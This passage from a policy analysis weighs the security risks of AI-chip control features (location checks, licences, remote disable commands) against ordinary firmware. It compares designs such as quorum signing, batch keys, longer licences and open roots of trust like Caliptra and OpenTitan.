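### Six points of comparison

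The table compares two kinds of ordinary firmware with the mildest control feature and the most drastic ones. Firmware on the baseboard management controller (BMC) serves the server's owner, while only the chip maker can write the GPU's firmware.

| | BMC firmware | The GPU's own firmware | Location check run as ordinary software | Licence or disable command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Can cut the server's power and change what it starts from | Controls the chip | Can ask the chip for a signature | Can stop the chip |
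| Reach of one compromise | Machines with the same flaw that the intruder can contact | Many chips, if the intruder can also deliver the firmware | Sites that run the same agent | Every chip that depends on the authority |
| Dependence on an outside party | For repairs | For repairs | A verifier expects regular answers | An authority decides whether the chip runs |
| Ease of patching | Slow, because several companies are involved | The maker writes the fix and the owner installs it | Fairly easy | Possible in firmware, impossible in silicon |
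| Visibility to the owner | Partial, or good with open-source firmware | Poor | Good if the maker publishes the code | Poor unless the design is public |
| Ability to switch it off | The owner can disconnect it | None | Possible, though silence looks suspicious | None, by design |

Control features are not unusually privileged compared with ordinary firmware. An intruder in a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can already turn off eight accelerators, and a forged disable command would cause the server's owner much the same loss. A location agent that runs as an ordinary program has far less power than a BMC or a disable feature.

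The larger difference is in how many chips one attack can reach. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher who examined the RAND and CNAS proposals, considered how an attacker's costs grow with the number of chips. If every chip has the same mistake in its code, an attacker can write one exploit and reuse it on all of them at little extra cost. If the attacker must use special equipment to extract a different secret from each chip, every additional chip adds to the cost. Rohlf was considering a country trying to free its own chips from control, but the reasoning also applies to an outsider, who must first get access to the chips.

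Exploits for baseboard management controllers (BMCs) are also reusable, but each works against a limited number of targets because operators divide their networks and server makers ship different products and versions. A disabling scheme lowers those barriers because it works only if every site accepts orders or licences from one authority.

Difficulty of patching distinguishes control features from ordinary firmware less than critics suggest. Rohlf expects control features to be harder to patch than ordinary software because the chip may belong to an adversary who will refuse the fix, but a lawful owner would normally want it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that older chips could keep their flaws after the rules and mechanisms had changed, which would burden security teams that already struggle with products past the end of support.

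Ordinary firmware can also lose support, but an operator can disconnect an unsupported baseboard management controller and keep using the server. If a chip needs a new licence every two weeks, its owner can isolate it only by carrying licences in by hand, and the licensing authority must keep issuing them for as long as anyone uses the chip.

### The chip maker's update key

Nvidia could in principle already disable its customers' GPUs. Each GPU loads firmware signed by Nvidia, and the signature check would accept a version that stopped the GPU from computing, as long as Nvidia had signed it. Someone who stole the signing key could also disable the GPUs, as could a government that ordered Nvidia to cooperate. Owners have tolerated this risk for years. By this argument, a control feature only formalizes a power that the chip maker has always had.

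This is the best argument that control features add little risk, and its premise is correct. Its weakness is that a signature only lets a chip load firmware, and somebody still has to put that firmware on the machine. In a data centre, the owner or a contractor normally does this through the driver or the management controllers. Nvidia ships part of the GPU's firmware inside the driver package, so an operator who keeps an old driver also keeps the old version of that firmware.

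At the air-gapped financial site with five driver versions, for example, a bad update could have reached every machine only if someone had carried it in and installed it.

Owners can delay an update more easily than they can inspect one. Without the firmware's source code, an operator can only check the signature and version number, read the release notes, and watch how a few test machines behave. Suppose an operator with 100,000 chips installs each update on 1 per cent of them and waits 14 days before continuing. If an attacker with Nvidia's signing key sent out firmware that stopped chips immediately, this test would limit the loss to 1,000 chips. But firmware that behaved normally for a month before stopping them would pass the test and eventually disable all 100,000.

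A disabling feature can remove even this limited check. An order to stop takes effect when a chip receives it, so an operator cannot test it on a thousand chips first. When a licence expires, the owner has no installation to postpone. CrowdStrike's faulty file likewise bypassed the setting that some customers had used to delay updates.

If a location check runs as ordinary software, the chip's owner still controls what enters the system. The owner installs the agent, can hold back updates, and after installation lets in only a random number for the chip to sign.

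Compulsory updates, which the flexHEG proposal might include, could make the theft of an existing signing key more dangerous, even though they involve no order to stop and may not need a new key. If a chip blocks itself after a missed update deadline, its owner must install the update by then to keep using it. A thief who had the signing key and could pass off malicious firmware as the official release would then have less need to break into data centres one by one, because owners would install the firmware themselves.

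A control feature that adds a second signing key increases the chance that a key will be stolen. Suppose the chip maker has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing its firmware key, and a separate authority has a 2 per cent chance of losing the key that signs disable commands. If the two risks are independent, the chance that thieves get at least one key in a year is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or about 3 per cent. These numbers are invented, but adding a second key that can stop chips cannot lower the total risk of theft.

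The update-key argument is also relevant to whether a feature needs special hardware. Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, has cautioned that firmware or software may achieve the same ends. If a chip maker can add a location check through an update, a government has less reason to demand permanent circuits, and the maker can fix a flaw in the check the same way.

Rohlf says firmware is much cheaper and more flexible than dedicated hardware, but he expects a hostile state to extract the code and search it for mistakes, and he thinks disguising the code would not guarantee security. He also wants designers to assume that an adversary will find and exploit any flaw. This favours hardware for a government worried about smuggling, but being able to repair the feature probably matters more to a lawful owner worried about outsiders.

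### An illustrative calculation

A feature that can disable chips could create more risk than an ordinary firmware flaw even if it were harder to attack, because a successful attack could stop more chips. The following figures are hypothetical, since nobody has data on how often attackers would succeed against a feature that does not yet exist. Suppose an ordinary firmware flaw has a 10 per cent chance each year of letting an attacker stop 50,000 chips. The expected loss is 5,000 chips a year. If a better-defended disabling feature had only a 2 per cent chance each year of being successfully attacked, but an attack would stop a million chips, the expected loss would be 20,000 chips a year, four times as high.

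| Case | Chance per year | Chips stopped | Expected chips stopped per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firmware flaw | 10% | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Flaw in a disabling feature | 2% | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Flaw in a report-only feature | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Report-only feature, if 1 in 20 successful attacks leads to a way of stopping chips | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The disabling feature's designers would have to cut the yearly chance of a successful attack to 0.5 per cent, or one success every 200 years on average, to bring its risk down to that of the ordinary flaw.

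For a report-only feature the ranking reverses, and the expected loss in the last row is only a fifth of the ordinary flaw's. An attacker who compromised a million location agents might obtain or falsify a million reports, but would not stop a chip. The expected loss is still above zero because a flaw in the agent could give an intruder a foothold from which to attack something more important. If regulators later required chips to stop after a failed check, the feature would move up to the second row. The table counts only stopped chips, so it leaves out the theft of a registry, which may be the worst thing that could happen to a location scheme.

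The comparison between the first two rows is less certain than the fourfold gap suggests. Owners face many ordinary flaws, and five independent flaws like the one in the first row would have a combined expected loss of 25,000 chips a year, more than the disabling feature's 20,000. The length of the outage also matters. If an attack through a BMC damaged hardware that took 20 days to replace, while the authority could restore disabled chips in two, owners would lose 100,000 chip-days a year to the ordinary flaw and 40,000 to the disabling feature.

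But the control feature's risk adds to that of the ordinary flaw. In the original example, the expected loss rises from 5,000 chips a year to 25,000. A government deciding whether to require the feature should consider that increase of 20,000, regardless of which risk is larger.

The losses would also differ in frequency and scale. Over ten years, the ordinary flaw has a 65 per cent chance of stopping chips at least once, compared with 18 per cent for the disabling feature. The flaw would stop fifty thousand chips, which is a serious problem for one or two cloud companies, but their customers could mostly go elsewhere. A successful attack on the feature would stop a million chips at once, and all their users would look for replacements at the same time.

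### Disputes in which the sides mean different features

Nvidia made the best-known case against control features in a statement in August 2025. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* attributes the statement to David Reber, the company's chief security officer, and judges that he was addressing American lawmakers at least as much as Beijing. Nvidia argues that secure systems depend on several layers of safeguards, so that no single weakness can compromise or shut down the whole, and that a kill switch in silicon would be such a weakness, "a permanent flaw beyond user control". The company contrasts this with Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in ordinary processors that governments and industry worked together to eliminate once researchers had found them.

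Reber's argument is sound against a remote disable command and against an off-switch that depends on one authority, like Petrie's. It also applies to Nvidia's own firmware signing key, which Reber did not discuss. That key is a single secret that gives its holder power over a very large number of GPUs. The argument does not apply to a location agent, which cannot stop a chip.

Nvidia does not rule out such an agent. In its statement, it supports open and transparent software for monitoring and diagnosing GPUs, provided that the software works with the user's knowledge and consent. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia's own remark that software features under the user's control "are not hardware backdoors", and says a ping-based check is such a feature.

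It argues that the location software would not be a backdoor, a kill switch or spyware. A backdoor gives hidden, undocumented access to a system, but this software would be open to view and would use the authenticated channels that Nvidia already uses for attestation. Nor would it turn a chip off remotely, as a kill switch does; the chip would keep working normally even if someone moved it to another country. Spyware collects private data without consent, while the check would establish only that a chip was within about 50 miles of a certain place. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also says that checks based on signal delay require neither a kill switch nor a backdoor.

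By those definitions the supporters are right, but two parts of their answer are weaker. CAIS Action Fund says that the chip's owner would control the software, but a law requiring the software would have to take away some of that control, or smugglers could remove the software. The group also says that the check would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities". That is true of a software update, but it leaves out vulnerabilities in the software.

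Critics focus on that omission. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports their concern that "calling home" opens an attack surface that someone could use for surveillance or sabotage. An attacker could exploit an accidental flaw without needing a deliberate backdoor. The concern is fair, but the size of the risk depends on how the maker builds the check, and an agent with few privileges offers little scope for sabotage.

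The Center for Cybersecurity Policy goes further and warns that the Act's mechanism could let attackers disable chips entirely. But its evidence concerns other features. It cites a section of the Senate's bill that would have officials study ways to change the functions of illegally acquired chips, and RAND's and CNAS's ideas for licences and limits. The warning was a reasonable reading in 2025 of where the law might lead. The later House drafts dropped that study, so the warning now applies to proposals outside the Act.

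Some of those proposals come from one of the Act's own sponsors, Bill Foster. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in 2025 that he wanted rules on tracking chips and on preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk that May, Foster (2025) likewise combined circuitry that proves a chip's location with time-limited licences.

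The Act included only the tracking. But according to Newsroom America, Foster said in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, requiring advanced GPUs to have a licence that is verified before a chip can connect. People who fear that a location mandate will lead to an off-switch can therefore point to a legislator who openly wants both. This doesn't show that the location check is itself an off-switch, because Congress would have to pass a second law and chipmakers would have to build a second feature.

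Confusion over features also explains part of the disagreement about deadlines. Critics cited by CSIS said the original six-month deadline was unrealistic because major design changes to a chip take two to three years. Transformer reports an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that a rollout might take as little as six months. Both estimates can be true, since the first is for new hardware and the second is for an update to chips that already hold the necessary key. The June 2026 amendment set a one-year deadline and barred physical changes for location checks, which is closer to the update that supporters had in mind.

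Nvidia's 2025 distinction between optional and imposed features has since become less clear. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, Fleet Intelligence began as optional software that the company officially marketed for managing fleets of GPUs. But when Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it, the company presented it as a way to verify chips' identity and location for government audits. Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the company had deployed the software to help detect and prevent smuggling (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

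In practice, Nvidia now accepts mandatory reporting by read-only software for some customers but still rejects hardware that can disable a chip. The Act's supporters ask for something close to that kind of reporting and say they also oppose such hardware.

### Disputes over facts

The public evidence does not support the accusation that Nvidia's H20 chip contained a backdoor. The H20 was a less powerful GPU that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls on sales to China. The US government stopped its export in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. CSIS reports that within weeks, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip. According to CPO Magazine, the regulator demanded documents and attributed its claims of location tracking and remote shutdown to unnamed American experts.

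CPO Magazine found no publicly available evidence for the charge, which Nvidia denied. A reader commenting on Schneier's post about the announcement quoted a news report in which Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology, said he was "skeptical" because the announcement gave so little detail. Other readers said that a GPU inside a server does not handle the server's network traffic, so another component would have to pass on a shutdown order. This makes a secret remote switch harder to use but does not rule it out, because altered firmware could also respond to a date or to particular data.

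The claim that Nvidia's chips can be tracked is more plausible than the claim that they can be shut down remotely. Nvidia's recent GPUs contain parts that a location check could use. Foster told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built in, and the independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. Petrie told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows that the processors contain the necessary key. The Chinese regulator may have mistaken remarks like these about what Nvidia could build for descriptions of what it had built. No comparable remarks support the claim about remote shutdown, although proposals for such a feature were circulating in Washington at the time.

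The denial would be difficult to prove. One of Schneier's readers suggested grinding a sample chip down layer by layer and comparing it with one known to be good. That might expose an unexpected circuit, but the investigators would first need a chip they trusted, and the method would not reveal what a future firmware update might do. Nvidia could settle more of the question by letting outsiders examine its firmware.

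A second factual dispute is whether location checks are feasible. In its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association called the mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible. It opposed "blanket mandates" and warned against rushing to legislate costly and unproven security features. In July 2025, the association and other industry groups had asked Congress for a comprehensive review of feasibility and standards before any legislation, according to Transformer.

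The available evidence weakens the claim that such controls are infeasible. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and says that prototypes already work on the H100. Foster's account of what Nvidia's representatives told him in private also suggests that the tracking measures in the Act are feasible, but it does not cover the licences he now wants, so it does not show that Nvidia thinks those are practical. Fleet Intelligence is already in wide use.

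Cost is not a strong objection to the software either. The firmware update is cheap, and CSIS estimates that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 trusted servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Companies would also have to pay for audits, legal work and incident response plans, but CSIS gives no total for these.

The objection that the software is untested is harder to dismiss. Transformer reports that the H100 demonstration used servers from Google's cloud service, which suggests that an operator could set up a network quickly. But showing that the timing works does not test whether the software can withstand an attack, and neither does installing it widely. CAIS Action Fund complains that the trade groups want proof at global scale before any mandate, then cite the lack of deployment as a reason to doubt the technology. The complaint is justified for doubts about whether the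 technology works, but security can be tested earlier, because a maker can pay outsiders to attack the software long before it is on a million chips.

The last dispute is about how customers would react. CSIS expects foreign buyers to turn to suppliers that seem more neutral if American chips become associated with built-in enforcement, and compares this with allies' second thoughts about buying the F-35 fighter. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a government mandate would give the impression that American control is deepening. On this view, the same software damages confidence more if the law requires it than if a company chooses it.

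Part of the industry disagrees. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a June 2026 letter in which six companies argued that verification would reassure buyers and sellers and "lead to increased sales, faster export approvals". Both sides are predicting how buyers will behave, with little evidence. The H20 affair shows that a chip can come under suspicion even if it has no known control feature, so avoiding a mandate would not guarantee trust. It also shows how readily a foreign regulator can use talk of such features against an American company. Nvidia's new requirement for overseas cloud companies will provide better evidence once it takes effect, because those companies will have to either accept the software or buy their chips elsewhere.

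## Designs that lower the risk and what they give up

Every feature that can stop a chip needs a rule for what the chip does when an expected message doesn't arrive. The owner may be a smuggler who disconnected the chip on purpose, or an honest company whose licensing authority is under attack. A fail-closed chip stops in both cases, which enforces the restrictions well but lets attackers shut down lawful owners' chips. A fail-open chip keeps running, which protects lawful owners but lets smugglers evade the restrictions by disconnecting the chip.

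Better engineering cannot remove this conflict, because the chip cannot tell the two situations apart. Designers can choose how long a chip can go without contact, how many chips one failure affects and how much a chip slows down. Most choices that help the owner weaken enforcement by roughly the same amount.

### Sharing a key among several holders

Quorum signing reduces the danger from one stolen key or one corrupt official. Suppose five organisations each hold a key, and chips act on a message only if at least three of them have signed it. An attacker would have to compromise three holders to forge a message, and put three out of action to block one, because the other three can still sign if only two are missing. If chips required all five signatures, a forger would have to compromise every holder, but losing any one holder would block every message.

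Suppose attackers have a 5 per cent chance each year of compromising any given holder, independently of the others. The chance that they compromise at least three of the five is

10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single key. The next table assumes that each holder also has a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable when the authority needs a signature.

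| Signatures required | Chance of misuse | Chance of blockage |
|---|---|---|
| Single key | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

The safest signing threshold for a lawful owner depends on what the signatures authorise, so the compromise of three out of five holders is not always best. With a remote disable command, owners are safest if all five holders must sign, because a blocked quorum only means that nobody can stop the chips. With a dead-man's switch, a blocked quorum means that no licences are issued, so owners are safest if one or two signatures are enough. The government then bears a higher risk of forged licences.

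The arithmetic also depends on the holders failing independently, but they might buy the same model of signing machine, run the same software, or answer to the same government. If attackers have a 1 per cent chance each year of finding a flaw that compromises all five holders at once, the chance of misuse with three signatures rises from 0.12 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Almost all of that comes from the shared flaw, so requiring five signatures barely reduces it.

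Holders can also sign a bad message in good faith. If one computer prepares every request, an intruder there could present a forged order as a routine one, and all five holders might approve it. To prevent this, each holder has to check the request against its own records. Manual checks are practical for disable orders, which should be rare, but hardly practical for Petrie's off-switch, which might need some 23,000 licences a second. Five automatic services would have to sign those, and if they all applied the same rules to the same data, they would make the same mistakes.

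A related idea is to require several parties to approve a large training run before it starts. Ansari classes it as speculative, with no prototype. His open questions include what should happen when a signatory does not respond. This is the original conflict again, because an attacker could cut off objectors to get an order through if silence counts as consent, or cut off signatories to block a licence if silence counts as refusal.

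### Separate keys for batches of chips

A maker can divide a million chips into 20 batches of 50,000, each with its own authority key. A thief who steals one key can then reach at most 50,000 chips.

Splitting a million chips into 20 equal batches, each with its own key, limits the worst case without necessarily lowering the average loss. If each key independently has a 2 per cent chance of theft each year, the chance that thieves get at least one is about 33 per cent. The expected number of chips within their reach is 20,000 a year, the same as with one key for all million. Owners still benefit, because their customers could probably rent other chips if one batch stopped, but not if all million did. But if the authority keeps all 20 keys in one vault, thieves may get every key in a single break-in.

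A minor flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for a root of trust, affected only devices that shared an unlock key. DevGuard's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) explains that an attacker with access to a chip maker's signing service could take a token issued to unlock one device for debugging and use it on another with the same key. The flaw scored 1.8 out of 10 for severity.

Batch keys also create more work. The authority has to guard and back up 20 keys, and keep and protect a record of which key controls which chips. Operators have to plan around batches too, because a training cluster built from several batches could halt if any one of them stopped, and a site filled from a single batch could lose all its chips at once. An operator with two sites would do best to fill each from a different batch.

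### Longer licences

If chips hold 90-day licences and renew them when 60 days remain, the licence service could be down for almost two months without stopping any chip. But a smuggled chip would also keep running for 60 to 90 days after the authority decided to stop renewing its licence.

An extra 75 days matters little for export control, because it is about 4 per cent of a chip's five-year working life. But the delay would make a scheme meant to halt AI development in an emergency almost useless, because a developer could finish a 60-day training run before the first chip stopped. Governments that want one licence system to serve both purposes will have to choose the shorter period, which is more dangerous for lawful owners.

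Petrie suggests licences that last for days in his main design, though he considers monthly ones for a variant without cryptography. Neither period would help much after a power cut, because his blocks lose their allowance whenever the power goes off. A chip could store its allowance in permanent memory instead, but then a smuggler would try to restore an old value. To prevent that, the designer would need to add another circuit, a counter that can only move in one direction, and make sure it works correctly.

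### Delayed, staged and partial effect

Chips could wait three days after receiving a disable order and accept a cancellation in the meantime. They could also stop in stages. If each chip used the last two digits of its serial number to set its stopping day, 1 per cent might stop on the first day, 10 per cent by the second and the rest on the fourth. A forged order that the authority noticed and cancelled within a day would then stop 10,000 chips out of a million. This would give owners something like the trial period they already have with firmware updates.

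The chip itself must enforce the delay, because a thief who has copied the key can ignore a rule that exists only in the authority's software. The chip therefore needs a clock that nobody can set forward, and the cancellation needs its own key, preferably held by different people. An attacker who could also cut the network after sending the order would still block the cancellation. The authority gives up surprise, since a smuggler who learns of the order has three days to disconnect chips that have not yet received it.

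Another design slows chips instead of stopping them. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a full shutdown is too drastic, because not every threat requires one and it disrupts other work on the same system. It proposes a mechanism that can reduce performance by degrees. Ansari reports that RAND compared its own licensing scheme, which also slows chips, to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that locks and unlocks processor features.

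For a lawful owner, the lowest speed that the hardware allows matters most. If no order could take a chip below half speed, an attack on a million chips would remove at most the computing power of 500,000, and most services could continue with delays. But a smuggler's chips would also keep at least half their speed. With gradual control, an owner may also mistake a small malicious slowdown for an ordinary fault and never report it.

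### Features that only report

The surest way to prevent a control feature from stopping chips is to give it no connection to their power, speed or links. But the government then gives up automatic enforcement. When a report shows a chip in the wrong country, officials have to act against the people or companies involved, for example by fining the buyer or refusing it further exports. Such penalties should deter a cloud company that wants next year's chips, but they are much less of a deterrent to a front company set up for one shipment.

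A feature built for reporting may also later be extended to disable chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that location reports could reveal where smuggled chips had ended up, and in the same sentence mention "deactivating them in export-controlled countries". A chip maker can make this extension difficult by leaving out the wiring needed to disable the chip, so that a change of policy would require new chips instead of a firmware update.

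### Working offline

A remote attacker cannot send a forged order to a chip on an isolated network. Staff can still bring in licences on a storage device, and a guard computer can check the files strictly because every entry has the same length and format. Each site would need about 26 deliveries a year if licences lasted 14 days and four if they lasted 90 days, or 12 if chips renewed their 90-day licences when 60 days remained.

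The couriers and storage devices become part of the attack surface, since an attacker could bribe a courier or hide malicious software on a device. Security fixes also take longer to arrive. The enforcer can no longer run live checks, which need a ping to travel to the chip and back within milliseconds. It would have to send inspectors to such sites instead, which is reasonable for a few military or financial data centres but expensive for thousands of ordinary ones.

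### Small, open and carefully checked designs

A smaller feature has fewer places for mistakes, and publishing its design lets outsiders look for them. Caliptra and OpenTitan, two open-source roots of trust, are the most relevant examples. Neither is a control feature, but a designer could build one on either. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend them for the processor in their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees.

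Caliptra is the closer of the two to AI accelerators. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* describes it as a block that makers build into data-centre processors, including GPUs, to provide an identity, a record of the firmware the chip started and attestation. Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and AMD are partners in the project, which released version 2.1 of the design in October 2025 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). *CHIPS Alliance 2025* (Mains, 2026) reports widespread adoption in chips for cloud computing, memory and storage, though Mains was running the alliance at the time and had reason to present its progress favourably.

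Outsiders have been examining Caliptra since its early versions. Microsoft hired NCC Group to assess version 0.9, and NCC Group published the results in its *Public Report* (2023). According to CHIPS Alliance (2026), engineers from lowRISC, Google, Microsoft and other organisations have extended the tests for version 2.2 to more individual parts, including the encryption circuits and the processor core.

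OpenTitan has taken longer to reach customers. Google announced in March 2026, in *OpenTitan shipping in production*, that the chip was on sale inside Chromebook laptops after seven years of work. Its tests exercise more than 90 per cent of the design's code and functions, and over 40,000 of them run every night. Google expected to begin using the chip in its data centres later in 2026. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC has tested the physical chips against a strong attacker, which led to several hardening measures, according to its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*.

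Despite this effort, the designs are not free of serious flaws. OSV's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes one that came to light in August. During an update, Caliptra checked the new firmware in one area of memory and then loaded it. An intruder who already controlled another processor on the same chip could change the firmware between the two steps. Attestation still reported the fingerprint of the version that had passed the check, so a verifier would not have detected the change.

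The flaw was in Caliptra's read-only start-up code, which can't be changed after a chip is made. A corrected version therefore protects only new chips, and older ones stay vulnerable unless the maker can block the attack elsewhere in the chip. Sharing one well-tested design probably gives each chip maker a better root of trust than it would have built alone, but a flaw like this one can affect all their products.

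Formal verification can rule out some mistakes that testing misses. Engineers write down what a circuit should do and then prove mathematically that it does so for every possible sequence of inputs. Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* describes such a proof for a secure processor core. lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains OpenTitan, has adapted the proof to OpenTitan's main processor. The article warns against relying on any single verification method.

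A dispute over the cryptographic library libcrux supports that warning. The library's developers had promoted it as offering the highest level of assurance, but in late 2025 it produced wrong results on some platforms without an error message, according to Symbolic Software (2026). The firm then reported further defects. A proof covers only the parts that somebody has specified and checked, so the surrounding code can still be wrong. Even a complete proof would not stop someone with a stolen key from misusing a disabling feature.

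This approach takes time and supports only a limited range of functions. OpenTitan took seven years to reach a laptop, while Nvidia replaces its data-centre GPUs far more often. Publishing a design also shows attackers where to look for flaws, though keeping it secret would hide those flaws from owners too.

### Keeping the feature away from model data

A chip maker can build a location check with no electrical path to the memory that holds model weights. This requires some extra silicon and design work, and the enforcer cannot use any rule that depends on seeing the data.

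Ansari compares three ways to build a meter for a chip's computing, mainly by how well they would resist a dishonest owner. Petrie's design is harder to defeat because it uses thousands of small blocks, but they have no protective case around them. The single processor in a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee is easier to enclose, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has yet published how much routing all the chip's traffic through it would slow the chip. The performance counters already in today's GPUs are the cheapest choice and the easiest to cheat, since firmware can access them and their designers meant them for debugging.

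The ranking changes if the threat is an outsider. Counters reveal how busy a chip is, but they do not contain model weights and cannot stop the chip. Small blocks can stop it, though each handles only one simple operation. The single processor could stop the chip and read everything that passes through it.

Ansari would use counters for domestic rules in the near term, where data-centre operators cooperate, and the enclosed processor for international verification. That makes sense for enforcement, but it would put the design that could harm owners most if compromised into chips covered by agreements between rival states. Those states' intelligence services are the attackers most able to break into it.

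### Narrow and broad features

O'Gara and colleagues make the best case for building more than a government needs today. They point out that new hardware takes a long time to reach the market and that nobody can predict which rules AI will require. They argue that researchers should therefore prepare flexible tools that governments and developers can later choose whether to use. Their report draws on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Gabriel Kulp, one of the report's lead writers, also led RAND's 2024 study of licensing and fixed sets of chips.

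They say the mechanisms would have to withstand skilled and well-funded attackers, possibly including states, and protect owners' trade secrets. They also warn that careless designs could give governments a new means of surveillance.

A tool built into a chip creates risk even if the government never uses it, which weakens the argument. The intruders at Vodafone Greece relied on a wiretapping function that the company had never bought. A broad feature gives the government a useful option, but the chip's owner bears most of the risk.

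A narrow feature is harder to adapt to new policies. A government that chose a simple location check and later wanted to limit training runs might have to wait years for engineers to design new chips. But once those chips were on sale, they could make up most of the world's AI computing power within about a year. This weakens the case for installing broad features in advance, as long as researchers keep developing them in the laboratory.

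### A way for owners to recover

Owners could also have a way to restart their chips without the authority's help. For example, each chip could have four emergency passes. Staff would use a pass by pressing a switch inside the server, and the chip would then run for seven days without a licence. The switch would have to be physical so that an intruder on the network could not use up the passes. The chip would count the passes in permanent memory, much as one of Petrie's blocks counts licences.

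With 14-day licences that chips renew after seven days, four passes would keep every chip running for at least the first 35 days of an outage, instead of seven. A smuggler could press the switch too, but would gain only 28 days, about 1.5 per cent of a chip's five-year working life. The main drawback would again be that every owner could delay an emergency pause by four weeks.

A reserve of licences would help after a power cut. Petrie's main design rules this out because each block generates its random number only after the power comes on. In one of his variants, however, the block forms the number from its own identity and a counter. Petrie does not suggest it, but the authority could then work out the next few numbers and sign licences for them in advance, and the owner could keep these in a safe. A thief who stole both the chips and the licences could use the chips until the licences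 ran out.

Owners also need a way to replace damaged firmware. Caliptra 2.1 supports "streaming boot", in which another component feeds the chip a clean copy as it starts. That might have helped after an attack like the one on Viasat's modems. Caliptra 2.1 also supports ownership transfer, which lets an owner endorse the code a chip will run. OpenTitan supports it too, and Google says it gives owners full control over when they update.

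Full owner control of the firmware is hard to combine with a compulsory feature, because the owner could refuse the update that contains it. A designer could split the firmware so that the authority signs a small part containing the control feature and the owner manages the larger part. The owner could then fix most flaws without waiting for anyone, but not those in the authority's part.

### Who should hold the switch

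A single government with the authority to disable chips can act quickly, but other countries have little reason to trust it. Ansari warns that concentrating this authority would create "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would reject. If buyers turn to other suppliers, CSIS expects companies in countries such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit.

The chip maker is a less obvious choice to sign disable orders, but it already holds the firmware signing key, so using it would not create another organisation for attackers to break into. However, it would still have to obey its own government's orders, and foreign customers know this.

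Sharing control of the chips among a group of governments would spread the power. Petrie and colleagues suggest that licences might need approval from all members or from a majority. Under majority rule, most members could combine to cut off the rest, while a unanimity rule would let any one member stop everybody's chips by refusing to sign licences. Unanimity is much safer for disable orders, because a single refusal keeps the chips running. Ansari finds that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

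The chip's owner could also control the switch. In September 2026, Nvidia announced a similar system with independent hardware monitoring that lets companies contain their own AI agents (Bosch, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform to Put Guardrails Around Autonomous AI*). An owner-controlled switch can disable stolen chips, and there is no central key for outsiders to steal. But it cannot enforce export rules against the owner, who would never use it for that purpose.

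A government and a chip's owner could share control, with the chip obeying a disable order only if both had signed it. Honest buyers could then work with the government to disable stolen chips, and someone who stole only the government's key could not disable the chips those buyers still had. A front company would refuse to sign, so the government would have to pursue it through customs and the courts, as it does now.

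### Measures, failures and costs

| Measure | Failures it addresses | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum signing | Theft of one key; one corrupt or absent holder | Speed; a high threshold blocks licences easily, and shared flaws defeat it |
| Batch keys | Theft or loss of one key affecting every chip | More keys to guard and records to keep |
| Longer licences | Outages of the licence service | Smuggled chips run longer; no quick pause |
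| Delayed and staged orders | Forged orders; mistakes by the authority | Surprise; chips need a trusted clock and a way to receive cancellations |
| Slowing instead of stopping | Total loss of service | Smugglers keep part of each chip's performance |
| Report-only feature | Shutdown through the feature itself | Automatic enforcement; a registry still needs protection |
| Offline operation | Remote attacks on the chip | Live location checks; deliveries cost money and repairs arrive later |
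| Small, open and checked design | Coding errors; hidden functions | Years of work and fewer functions; a shared flaw reaches many products |
| Separation from model data | Theft or alteration of weights through the feature | Strict workload verification |
| Owner's recovery path | Long outages; damaged firmware | A limited period of unlicensed use |
| Owner's signature on disable orders | Orders forged with the authority's key alone | Remote enforcement against dishonest buyers |
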